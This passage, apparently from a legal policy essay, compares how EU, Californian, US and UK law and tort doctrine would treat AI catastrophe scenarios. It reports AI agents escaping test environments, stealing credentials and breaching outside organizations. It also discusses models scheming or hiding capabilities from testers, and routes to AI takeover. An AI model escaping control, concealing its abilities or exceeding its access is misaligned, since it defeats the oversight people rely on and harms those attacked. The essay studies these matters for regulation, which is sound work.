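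Two other incidents drew less attention at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. It is unclear whether the company broke the law in either case, and LawAI suspects that this uncertainty is part of the reason for the silence.

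LawAI wants the AI Office to state that the duty covers attacks by models, and near misses that indicate a material increase in risk. It would also extend reporting to all four specified risks, so that a loss of control would be reportable in its own right. It has made a similar proposal in California, where an executive order calls for a new definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover events like the Hugging Face breach. Developers there would have to report any event on a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was harmed. Such a list is a better basis for a warning system than any list of harms, because a developer can tell that a model has escaped long before anyone knows how much damage it will do.

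### From the power cut to the permanent regime

| Scenario | Systemic risk under the Act? | Specified risk in the Code? | Serious incident once it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | Yes, if it took advanced capabilities | Cyber offence | Yes, because of the deaths |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | Yes, if it took advanced capabilities | Biological | Yes, from the first death |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | Yes | Loss of control | Probably, through rights or infrastructure |
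| 4. Gradual disempowerment | Arguable | No | No, unless one step causes a listed harm |
| 5. Permanent rule by a few | Probably | Not as such | Probably, through deaths or rights |

In the recoverable disaster, how closely the attackers supervised the AI system doesn't matter, because the Code covers models that either enable or carry out an attack. The 60 deaths would make the disaster a serious incident, but the damage to the power grid would not, since engineers repaired it within weeks.

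A low reporting threshold could help in the extinction pandemic, because a report on the first victims could reach the authorities in time to contain the disease. Under the Code, a company has ten days to report after it learns that its model contributed to a death, but it might not learn this until long after the first deaths, if at all.

A bloodless takeover is much easier to classify under the EU definition than under California's, because the EU definition covers harm to public security, fundamental rights and society, and does not require any loss of property. A system that took over only the army and lawmaking would therefore still pose a systemic risk.

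#### When the rulers own the model

Permanent rule by a few is not a loss of control, since the rulers still control their AI systems. The other specified risks cover some of the means the rulers might use, such as cyberattacks or mass manipulation, but not the regime itself.

The Code's reference to concentration of power closes much of this gap. A signatory would find it hard to defend leaving the subject out of its assessment entirely, since the scenario also fits several of the Code's contributing characteristics: a few people cause it, it harms everyone else, and nobody can reverse it. California's definition has no equivalent. Still, a signatory only has to consider the risk. If it concludes that its own model does not pose the risk, it has nothing to mitigate.

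The Code also creates a conflict of interest, because it has companies assess the risk of their own models, and a company's executives are among the people best placed to seize power with its model. The Code recognizes that senior managers can be "insider threats", but its protections against insiders mainly concern the theft, leaking or sabotage of models, and a chief executive with full authorization to use a model would not need to steal it. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, which are the systems a group seizing a state would want most.

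#### Harm that no single model causes

Gradual disempowerment plausibly harms society as a whole, and it affects the democratic processes that the recital mentions. It is also reasonably foreseeable, at least in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues described it in detail in 2025. It is less clear whether any one provider has to assess it.

Suppose that firms, ministries and courts hand over their decisions to AI systems, and that twenty companies each supply a twentieth of those systems. As in the earlier example, 91 percent of the future's expected value is lost after twenty years. Dividing the loss equally makes each company responsible for 4.55 percentage points. But if one company withdrew its model, its customers would switch to the other nineteen, so each company could truthfully say that its own model makes almost no difference to the outcome.

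The wording offers some support to both sides. Article 55 concerns risks that may stem from the use of general-purpose AI "models", in the plural, and a risk can stem from something that is not its only cause. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems", the number of users and the level of human oversight. Under the Code, companies also extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks, which is how they would notice a slow transfer of decisions. But the Code mostly refers to risks "stemming from the model", in the singular. Its definition of loss of control has the same limitation, because in this scenario people could shut down any particular model but could not manage without all of them. The reference to interactions does not cover every case either, since a court's AI system and a bank's could both replace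 human judgment without interacting.

A company that signs the Code probably has to consider gradual disempowerment, since the Code's terms are meant to be read in light of their purpose. It is much less clear that the company would have to do anything about it. Refusing to sell the model would achieve little, and the company does not control whether a ministry keeps enough trained staff to resume making its own decisions.

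The organizations that hand decisions over to AI have few duties of their own. The obligations on systemic risk apply to models but mostly not to the systems that other companies build on them, a gap Carey describes as a blind spot. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, including the administration of justice, apply from December 2, 2027. They would require a court to examine its own AI system, but not the combined effect of thousands of such systems.

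The AI Office could look at that combined effect because it receives reports from every major provider. But when the chairs of the drafting groups published the Code in July 2025, they warned that nobody at the office had the job of studying trends at the frontier of AI. The office has since begun some of this work, and in November 2026 it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. To detect gradual disempowerment, it would also have to track how many decisions institutions have handed over and whether they could take them back.

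### Who decides what to assess

Carey also objects that the Act leaves companies to determine much of what systemic risk means. Because they have the expertise, they can narrow it to the risks they know how to measure. A draft of the Code partly supports this objection, since it moved risks to fundamental rights from the main list to a list for "potential consideration". The final version keeps a similar division. Companies already test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the Code requires them to assess those risks. It mentions concentration of power, for which nobody has a standard test, only as an example.

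A fixed threshold avoids this problem but creates a worse one for existential risk. California's figure of 50 casualties is easy to apply, but a bloodless takeover may fall below it. The EU approach at least requires companies to consider such a takeover and explain their conclusions to a regulator. But its open wording is hardest to enforce for the broadest harms it covers. A court would probably uphold a fine against a company that never tested for loss of control, but would be more reluctant if the company had only failed to foresee that its model, along with nineteen others, might leave parliaments powerless in 2046. LawAI notes that the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so the four specified risks are likely to get most of the attention.

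Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

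In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report that the office had sent requests to both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face breach, and those to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

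Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders, backed by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself, because the Act's most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about their own models.

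## Bills that name existential threats and the disempowerment of humanity

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, would have the government test AI models, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves most of the testing to the companies that build them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it mentions "existential threats to humanity". A year later, lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills that would ban AI systems able to take power away from people, but none of the three bills has become law.

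### Existential threats without a definition

S. 2938 would create an AI testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a system without cooperating would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

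The testers would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". They would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight and evaluate whether the tested systems could "pose existential risks to humanity". The bill defines fifteen terms, including "computing power", but does not define "existential threats" or "existential risks".

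Developers must cooperate with the tests but do not have to pass them, so they have little reason to object. If the testers concluded that a model was likely to end humanity, the bill would not stop its developer from releasing it. The bill uses the word "existential" only in describing the government's tasks, as does the 2022 statute that defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

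Officials would therefore be the first to interpret the phrase. They could borrow the 2022 definition, since it is federal law on a related subject. The wording of S. 2938 gives that reading some support, because it lists existential threats separately from systems that "exceed human oversight or operational control", and courts normally try to give each item in a list its own meaning. If an existential threat is something other than a loss of control, extinction is the obvious candidate. But people also use "existential threat" loosely, and RAND's researchers read even the explicit 2022 definition broadly enough to consider people's loss of control over their environment. The Department of Energy could do the same under S. 2938.

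The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from, among other things, "existential risks", a term the bill does not define. An export official would have to decide whether the EU's AI Act is such a law, although the Act's rules for the most capable models never mention extinction.

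### Erosion as an incident

S. 2938 counts six things as an adverse AI incident:

- a loss of control;
- a risk that an adversary of the United States will use the system as a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, which means deceiving the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
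- an attempt to bring about any of these.

The definition sets no minimum for deaths or cost. A loss of control can be as serious as a system subverting its own shutdown or as minor as one operating "beyond the scope intended" by its operators. The Hugging Face breach would count, as would a customer service program that grants a refund against instructions. The bill can be this broad because an incident leads only to data and advice.

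The clause on erosion comes closer to describing gradual disempowerment than any casualty count does. Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, and because people can vote, strike or shop elsewhere. A healthy labor market is evidence that employers still need workers, civil liberties let people protest, and competition lets customers leave a company that treats them badly. The clause therefore concerns the causes of disempowerment, which officials can observe while there is still time to respond. A casualty count would stay at zero in the milder form of the scenario, where nobody dies, and would rise in the harsher form only after people had lost the means to prevent the deaths. The clause can also apply when nobody has broken a law and no AI system has disobeyed.

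The bill expressly lists erosion among the incidents. A lawyer could still object that an erosion is not an "incident", but a court would be reluctant to adopt a reading that leaves the clause covering nothing.

The word "and" is harder to interpret. Read literally, the clause requires that civil liberties, competition and labor markets all erode. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court split six to three over what "and" meant in a sentencing law. The literal reading may be better here. If AI translation put most human translators out of work within five years, they would suffer a serious loss, but humanity would be as much in charge as before. Gradual disempowerment would probably damage civil liberties and competition as well as labor markets.

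The bigger weakness is the testing method. The program would estimate the likelihood of an incident "for a given advanced AI system", mainly by having experts attack or provoke the model. Such tests can reveal whether a model will help write malicious software, but not what happens to wages and elections once a million organizations use it.

The annual reports to Congress could partly make up for this, since they must cover threats to labor markets and civil liberties. In the earlier example of a 1 percent monthly loss, 57 percent of the expected value would be gone after seven years, when the program would end unless Congress renewed it. Officials would see this in the reports only if they compared each one with the first, and by then people might be unable to recover what they had lost.

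### The Sanders-Casar ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, writes that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

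The bill defines superintelligence by two alternative tests. The cognitive test compares a system's abilities with those of humans. A system meets the disempowerment test if it could destroy humanity or take its power away. Exact wording matters a great deal in a criminal law, and this definition's wording changed during September. On September 3, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave one version. The summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave another. Stan's press account of the introduced bill also differs from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

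| Source | Cognitive test | Disempowerment test |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow human governments |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
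| Stan, on the introduced bill | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Roll Call, on the introduced bill | Exceeds human cognition across domains | Could destroy humanity |

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, agrees with Stan that the introduced version covers both destruction and disempowerment. Roll Call's shorter paraphrase would not cover a bloodless takeover. Adding "destruction" to the summary's wording probably changed little, because a system that can kill everyone can also disempower everyone, but it means prosecutors would not have to argue that point.

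The summary's example of overthrowing the US government is odder, because about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, and a system could bring down that government and leave most of humanity as powerful as before. As Stan and Cappelletti describe it, the test also doesn't require the disempowerment to be permanent. That omission is sensible in a ban on dangerous abilities, since nobody could say in advance whether a system able to seize power could keep it.

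### Would the bill ban current models?

If the summary's wording applied, the cognitive test would probably cover the best models already on the market. They write, translate, program and answer exam questions at least as well as most people, which is a broad range of tasks in the ordinary sense.

Under the wording that Stan reports, whether a model beats humans at most tasks depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model does better than an average adult on 80 of 100 mental tasks, but better than a specialist on only 30. It beats humans at most tasks if a court compares it with average adults, but not if the court compares it with specialists. The result also depends on who writes the list of tasks. A court would have to settle both points before it could send anyone to prison.

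Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is much narrower. Under S. 2938, a superintelligent system must be able to work on its own for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could get around human control. A system that could easily be modified to have all of these characteristics also qualifies. The Sanders-Casar summary repeats the phrase about cognitive performance almost word for word, but requires only that characteristic. This gives the looser definition to the bill that imprisons people for building superintelligence, while S. 2938 only studies it. Swapping the definitions would make more sense, because a criminal ban on a harmless system can ruin the people who built it, while studying one only wastes some money.

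The question may not matter much, because the bill has a further ban that is easier to break. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. They include the capacity to:

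- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes the first two abilities to today's models. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research. One can argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but it is much harder to argue that no current model can deceive a human, since any system that writes fluently can write a convincing lie.

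Under its reported wording, the bill would ban the leading models of 2026. Casar said it would not pause all AI, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. The bill would still allow a program that only reads X-rays, because such a program has none of these traits. But much of the medical research that people now do with general-purpose models would have to stop or move to weaker ones.

The sponsors' summary offers a possible solution, which is for the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This may be feasible for detailed knowledge of pathogens, but hardly for deception, because a model needs to understand what people believe both to teach them and to mislead them.

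Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the definition is so open-ended, a developer could take a risk without knowing whether it covered a model. Courts often interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor, so a judge unwilling to imprison an ordinary programmer might read the definition too narrowly to cover the dangerous cases.

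Cappelletti notes that the bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican Congress, although several employees of AI companies support it. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path "the most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

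In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A bill limited to self-improvement would be easier to pass, and self-improvement would be easier to test for, but the bill would leave out the disempowerment of humanity as a legal category.

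### Britain's test: can officials still do their jobs?

On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would create criminal offenses, restrict the precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban.

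The definition, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers an AI system that could seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they carry out their functions.

The most practical description of disempowerment in any of the bills is that a system could prevent the authorities from doing their work. Courts can apply this description without comparing the system with human intelligence or defining humanity's potential. Judges are used to questions about what an official's functions are and whether someone has obstructed them. Sienicki and Sienicki's test for disempowerment relies on similar questions.

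However, the definition is narrower in subject, because it covers one country's security rather than humanity as a whole. A system that could paralyze the British government for a month would meet it, even though the country would recover. A system that could take over every country except Britain might not meet it, at least until the damage affected British security.

The word "displace" is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. If a ministry hands its decisions to an AI system, the system has displaced human authorities in the ordinary sense of the word, even though they invited it. But the system must also be able to damage national security by doing so, and the minister who chose it would argue that it made the country safer.

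Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The quoted definition is broader than his speech, since it also covers a system that displaces the authorities while obeying a group of plotters.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 11 to ask him to support the bill. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel is a backbencher, and backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without the government's support. Parliament scheduled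 the next debate on the bill for November 13.

### Defining an ability instead of a harm

*Reason* complains that the Sanders-Casar bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That accurately describes a capability trigger, and acting before the harm is its main advantage for existential catastrophe, since a rule that applies only after the harm comes too late. Unlike the blocking power in Anthropic's draft, a capability trigger applies even if the catastrophe is ten years away or never comes. It also avoids the single-incident problem, because it depends on what a system can do rather than on an incident.

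A private citizen who builds a nuclear bomb already commits a crime, whether or not it ever explodes. Sanders and Casar say their 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors also use a threshold that applies before a bomb exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

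The comparison with uranium helps the sponsors only up to a point. Uranium has the same properties wherever it is, while an AI system's ability to disempower humanity depends on its surroundings. A model with no network connection can take over very little, but the same model might take over a great deal if it ran in ten thousand copies and managed the payment system. Its power also depends on how well people defend themselves and how much control they have already handed over. If institutions become more dependent on AI, a model that was legal in 2026 could meet the disempowerment test in 2036 without being changed, and its owner would be breaking the law because of what other people did.

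### Proving an ability that nobody can demonstrate

A prosecutor who relied on the disempowerment test would have to prove that a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Testers can examine the planning fairly easily by asking the system for a plan and judging whether it would work. But a prosecutor could fully prove that the system can carry out the plan only after it has done so, when courts could no longer punish anyone.

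Testers can try smaller versions in a closed environment, but a failure there is ambiguous. The system may lack the ability, the environment may have held it back, or it may have hidden what it can do. S. 2938 recognizes the last possibility, since hiding true capabilities is its first example of scheming. A short calculation shows how much concealment matters. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has the ability, and *h* the probability that a model with the ability would hide it. Assume that a model without the ability never looks dangerous. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is

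*hp* / (*hp* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10 percent and a capable model would hide its ability four times out of five, a clean result lowers *p* only to about 8 percent. If it would hide the ability one time in five, the result lowers *p* to about 2 percent. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless the testers have good reason to think that the model could not hide it.

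Defenders of a capability trigger can reply that testers can look for the abilities a system would need to disempower humanity, most of which are safe to examine, instead of testing for disempowerment directly. The precursor traits in the Sanders-Casar bill can serve as proxies. S. 2938 has a similar list for its reports to Congress: weaponization potential, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development. The bill also calls for blind evaluations where feasible, and for the attackers in its tests to be as skilled as sophisticated criminals.

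This reply solves the safety problem but not the accuracy problem. Physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows which AI abilities, at what level, are enough to disempower humanity, because it has never happened. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents as reasons for their bill. Those incidents show that AI agents can escape a test environment and attack another company, but not that the agents could have kept any power they gained.

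A proxy can also be too broad or too narrow. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so a ban on that ability alone would stop a lot of useful work. A system that is bad at hacking might still gain power by persuading people, or because people gave it control. A combination of traits is better evidence of danger than any single one. People may have no way to stop a system that can copy itself, break into computers and resist shutdown. If it has only one of these abilities, they still have some way to respond. S. 2938 requires a combination in its definition of superintelligence, but the Sanders-Casar bill bans each precursor by itself.

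There is still a reasonable case for the broader ban. Congress could repeal a ban that proved too broad, with the loss of some years of progress, but if the fears are correct, it might never get the chance to amend one that was too narrow. The strength of this argument depends on what other countries do, since an American ban would not prevent a company elsewhere from building the same system. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. His bill and Sobel's would both direct their governments to seek an agreement, but neither ban would depend on reaching one.

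### The five scenarios before anything has happened

| Scenario | S. 2938: adverse AI incident? | Sanders-Casar: banned system? | Sobel: banned system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | Yes, through infrastructure | Yes, if it can get around restrictions to hack | Doubtful |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | Probably, as weaponization | Yes, if it can help design the weapon | Doubtful |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | Yes, as loss of control | Yes | Yes, if it can displace British authorities |
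| 4. Gradual disempowerment | Yes, through erosion | Often, through the cognitive test | Arguable |
| 5. Permanent rule by a few | Probably | Yes, whoever gives the orders | Depends on who already governs |

Neither US bill's treatment of the recoverable disaster depends on how closely the attackers supervised the system. Sobel's definition probably does not apply, because ministers, police and courts can keep working while engineers repair part of the power grid.

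The disempowerment test may not cover the extinction pandemic. People plan the attack, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen, so a developer could argue that its model was never able to "carry out" the destruction of humanity by itself. If that argument succeeded, the ban would depend on the weapons trait. S. 2938 refers to weaponization by foreign adversaries, foreign terrorists or "another adversary of the United States Government", which presumably includes a group that wants to kill everyone.

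The disempowerment test fits a bloodless takeover almost exactly. It does not require $1 billion in lost property, as in California, or a breach of fundamental rights, as with incident reports in the EU. The only difficulty is proof, so prosecutors would probably rely on the cognitive test or a precursor trait instead.

No system plans anything in gradual disempowerment, so the disempowerment test does not cover it. The cognitive test may cover it by accident, because AI systems can replace people throughout an economy only if they do most of the work better, and the bill bans any single system that outperforms humans at most tasks. But a society could also hand control to many specialized systems that set prices, draft court judgments, or assign police patrols. None of them would outperform humans at most tasks, yet together they could leave people with as little influence as one general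 system would. Only the erosion clause in S. 2938, which leads to a report rather than a ban, clearly covers that version.

An advantage of banning abilities is that the ban covers a small group using AI to rule permanently, which definitions based on loss of control miss. Under the disempowerment test, a system that could disempower humanity is illegal even if it obeys its operators. Under S. 2938, the scenario would count as weaponization if the group were an adversary of the US government, or as erosion if it damaged competition and labor markets along with civil liberties.

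All three bills work less well if the group already holds office. Sobel's definition protects the "relevant human authorities", and the group would be those authorities. According to its summary, the Sanders-Casar bill forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the ban covers the government could depend on the word "entity". The new department would also decide which companies receive a charter, so a president who controlled it would have considerable power over who may build advanced AI. S. 2938 would require the Secretary of Energy to develop options in case superintelligence seems likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". Nationalization might keep a dangerous system away from a reckless company, but it would put the system under the control of whoever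 ran the executive branch.

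## Lawsuits: no one is left to compensate after extinction

None of these bills has become law, but people can already sue AI companies under laws that don't mention AI. Most people who sue over accidents seek money, which a court awards to a particular person for an injury that has already happened. Liability therefore depends on deaths, injuries and dollar losses, as does California's definition of catastrophic risk.

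### What a claim for damages needs

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury that the law recognizes. Damages then aim to put that person, as far as money can, where they would have been without the accident. This works fairly well for the recoverable disaster. Sixty families can sue, along with the hospitals and the power company. At $10 million per life, damages for the deaths would total $600 million, which a large AI company and its insurers could pay.

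A victim's relatives or estate can sue over a death, but the extinction pandemic would leave nobody to bring the claim, no judge to hear it and no company with assets to seize. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives a company no extra reason to avoid extinction. Its executives have a personal reason, since they would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of the harm.

Suing before the pandemic is also difficult, because courts rarely treat a risk as an injury. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), toxic waste had contaminated the plaintiffs' well water. The California Supreme Court held that they could normally recover for fear of cancer only if they were more likely than not to develop it. Under that standard, a one-in-ten chance of extinction would not be enough.

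In the disempowerment scenarios, the claimants are alive but may have no injury that courts recognize. Courts compensate people for lost political power when a particular person loses a particular right. In *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927), the US Supreme Court let a Black Texan seek damages from election officials who had refused him a ballot. In gradual disempowerment, everyone still gets a ballot, but voting no longer changes anything, and nobody broke a law in bringing that about.

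| Scenario | Living claimant? | Court able to act? | Recognized injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recoverable disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Extinction pandemic | No | No | Yes, but nobody can claim for it |
| 3. Bloodless takeover | Yes | Only if the AI system permits it | Mainly lost property |
| 4. Gradual disempowerment | Yes | In form | Probably not |
| 5. Permanent rule by a few | Yes | Not against the rulers | Yes, for those they kill, jail or rob |

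In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin conclude that legal doctrine built for existing technologies is poorly suited to highly capable AI, and they call for oversight during development. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability could do much more if courts or legislators changed how they calculate damages.

### Charging for extinction in a smaller accident

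In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of such disasters before one happens. Courts ordinarily award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Under Weil's proposal, if a company's conduct caused a survivable accident and also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

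A purely illustrative example shows how large they could be. Suppose that a way of running AI agents has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. That is 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million a life. The same practice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a related accident that does $100 million of damage. A court can charge the company only if that accident happens, and 999 times out of 1,000 it doesn't. For the company to expect to pay $80 billion, damages in the accident would have to reach

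$80 billion ÷ 0.001 = $80 trillion

That is roughly two thirds of annual world economic output, and it excludes any value for the people who might have lived later, who mattered most to Parfit.

The damages reach $80 trillion largely because the accident is so unlikely. If it had a one-in-ten chance of happening, $800 billion would be enough. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might cause no smaller accidents. For a takeover, a court would also have to put a dollar value on self-government, and there is no figure for that comparable to the $10 million per life.

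Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Weil would remove the first obstacle through strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*

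#### Who could pay $80 trillion?

No company could pay the award in the example. It is more than 1,200 times the value of the $64.35 billion share sale for which Anthropic set terms in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Once an award would bankrupt a company, making it larger has no further effect on the company's behavior. If the company and its insurers could pay at most $1 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident would have an expected cost to them of $1 billion, an eightieth of the $80 billion at stake.

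The company bears the full cost of the extinction risk only if

q × W ≥ p × H

where *q* is the probability of the survivable accident, *W* is the most that the company and its insurers can pay, *p* is the probability of extinction, and *H* is the harm of extinction, or $80 quadrillion for the deaths alone. If *W* is $1 trillion and *q* is 10 percent, the condition holds only while *p* is at most one in 800,000. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, the expected harm is $800 trillion, and the company could not pay that even if the accident were certain to happen. Punitive damages can thus price tiny risks of extinction far more accurately than the large ones that frighten people.

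Weil's answer includes compulsory insurance. The announcement for his Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to satisfy an insurer before anything went wrong. Insurers could not pay $80 trillion either, but a company may change its conduct even if it would pay for only part of the harm. A company with $1 billion of expected liability would have good reason to take a $100 million precaution that halves both risks, because the precaution would cut that liability by $500 million. The company would still refuse a $10 billion precaution with the same effect, although it would prevent $40 billion of expected harm.

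Companies might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the compensable harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Under that rule, a self-driving car crash would justify little or no punitive damages, since better braking doesn't prevent an AI takeover. An AI agent's escape from a test environment would justify more, because better containment helps prevent both escapes and a takeover.

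#### The constitutional ceiling

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy due process. The $80 trillion in the example is 800,000 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, punitive damages would be $900 million, or $900,000 in expectation.

An older case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more promising for Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where compensation was only $19,000. The lead opinion came close to Weil's idea by considering the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. It used the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a pair of glasses.

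However, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The Court added that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. The $80 billion of expected harm is $10 for each person alive. Dividing that by the one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident gives $10,000 per plaintiff, so all eight billion people would have to join the suit for the total to reach $80 trillion.

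A statute might allow larger awards, because the constitutional limits rest partly on a defendant's right to fair notice of the possible penalty, and a published formula would give that notice. But a formula alone would not convince a judge that an award of 800,000 times the compensation is reasonable.

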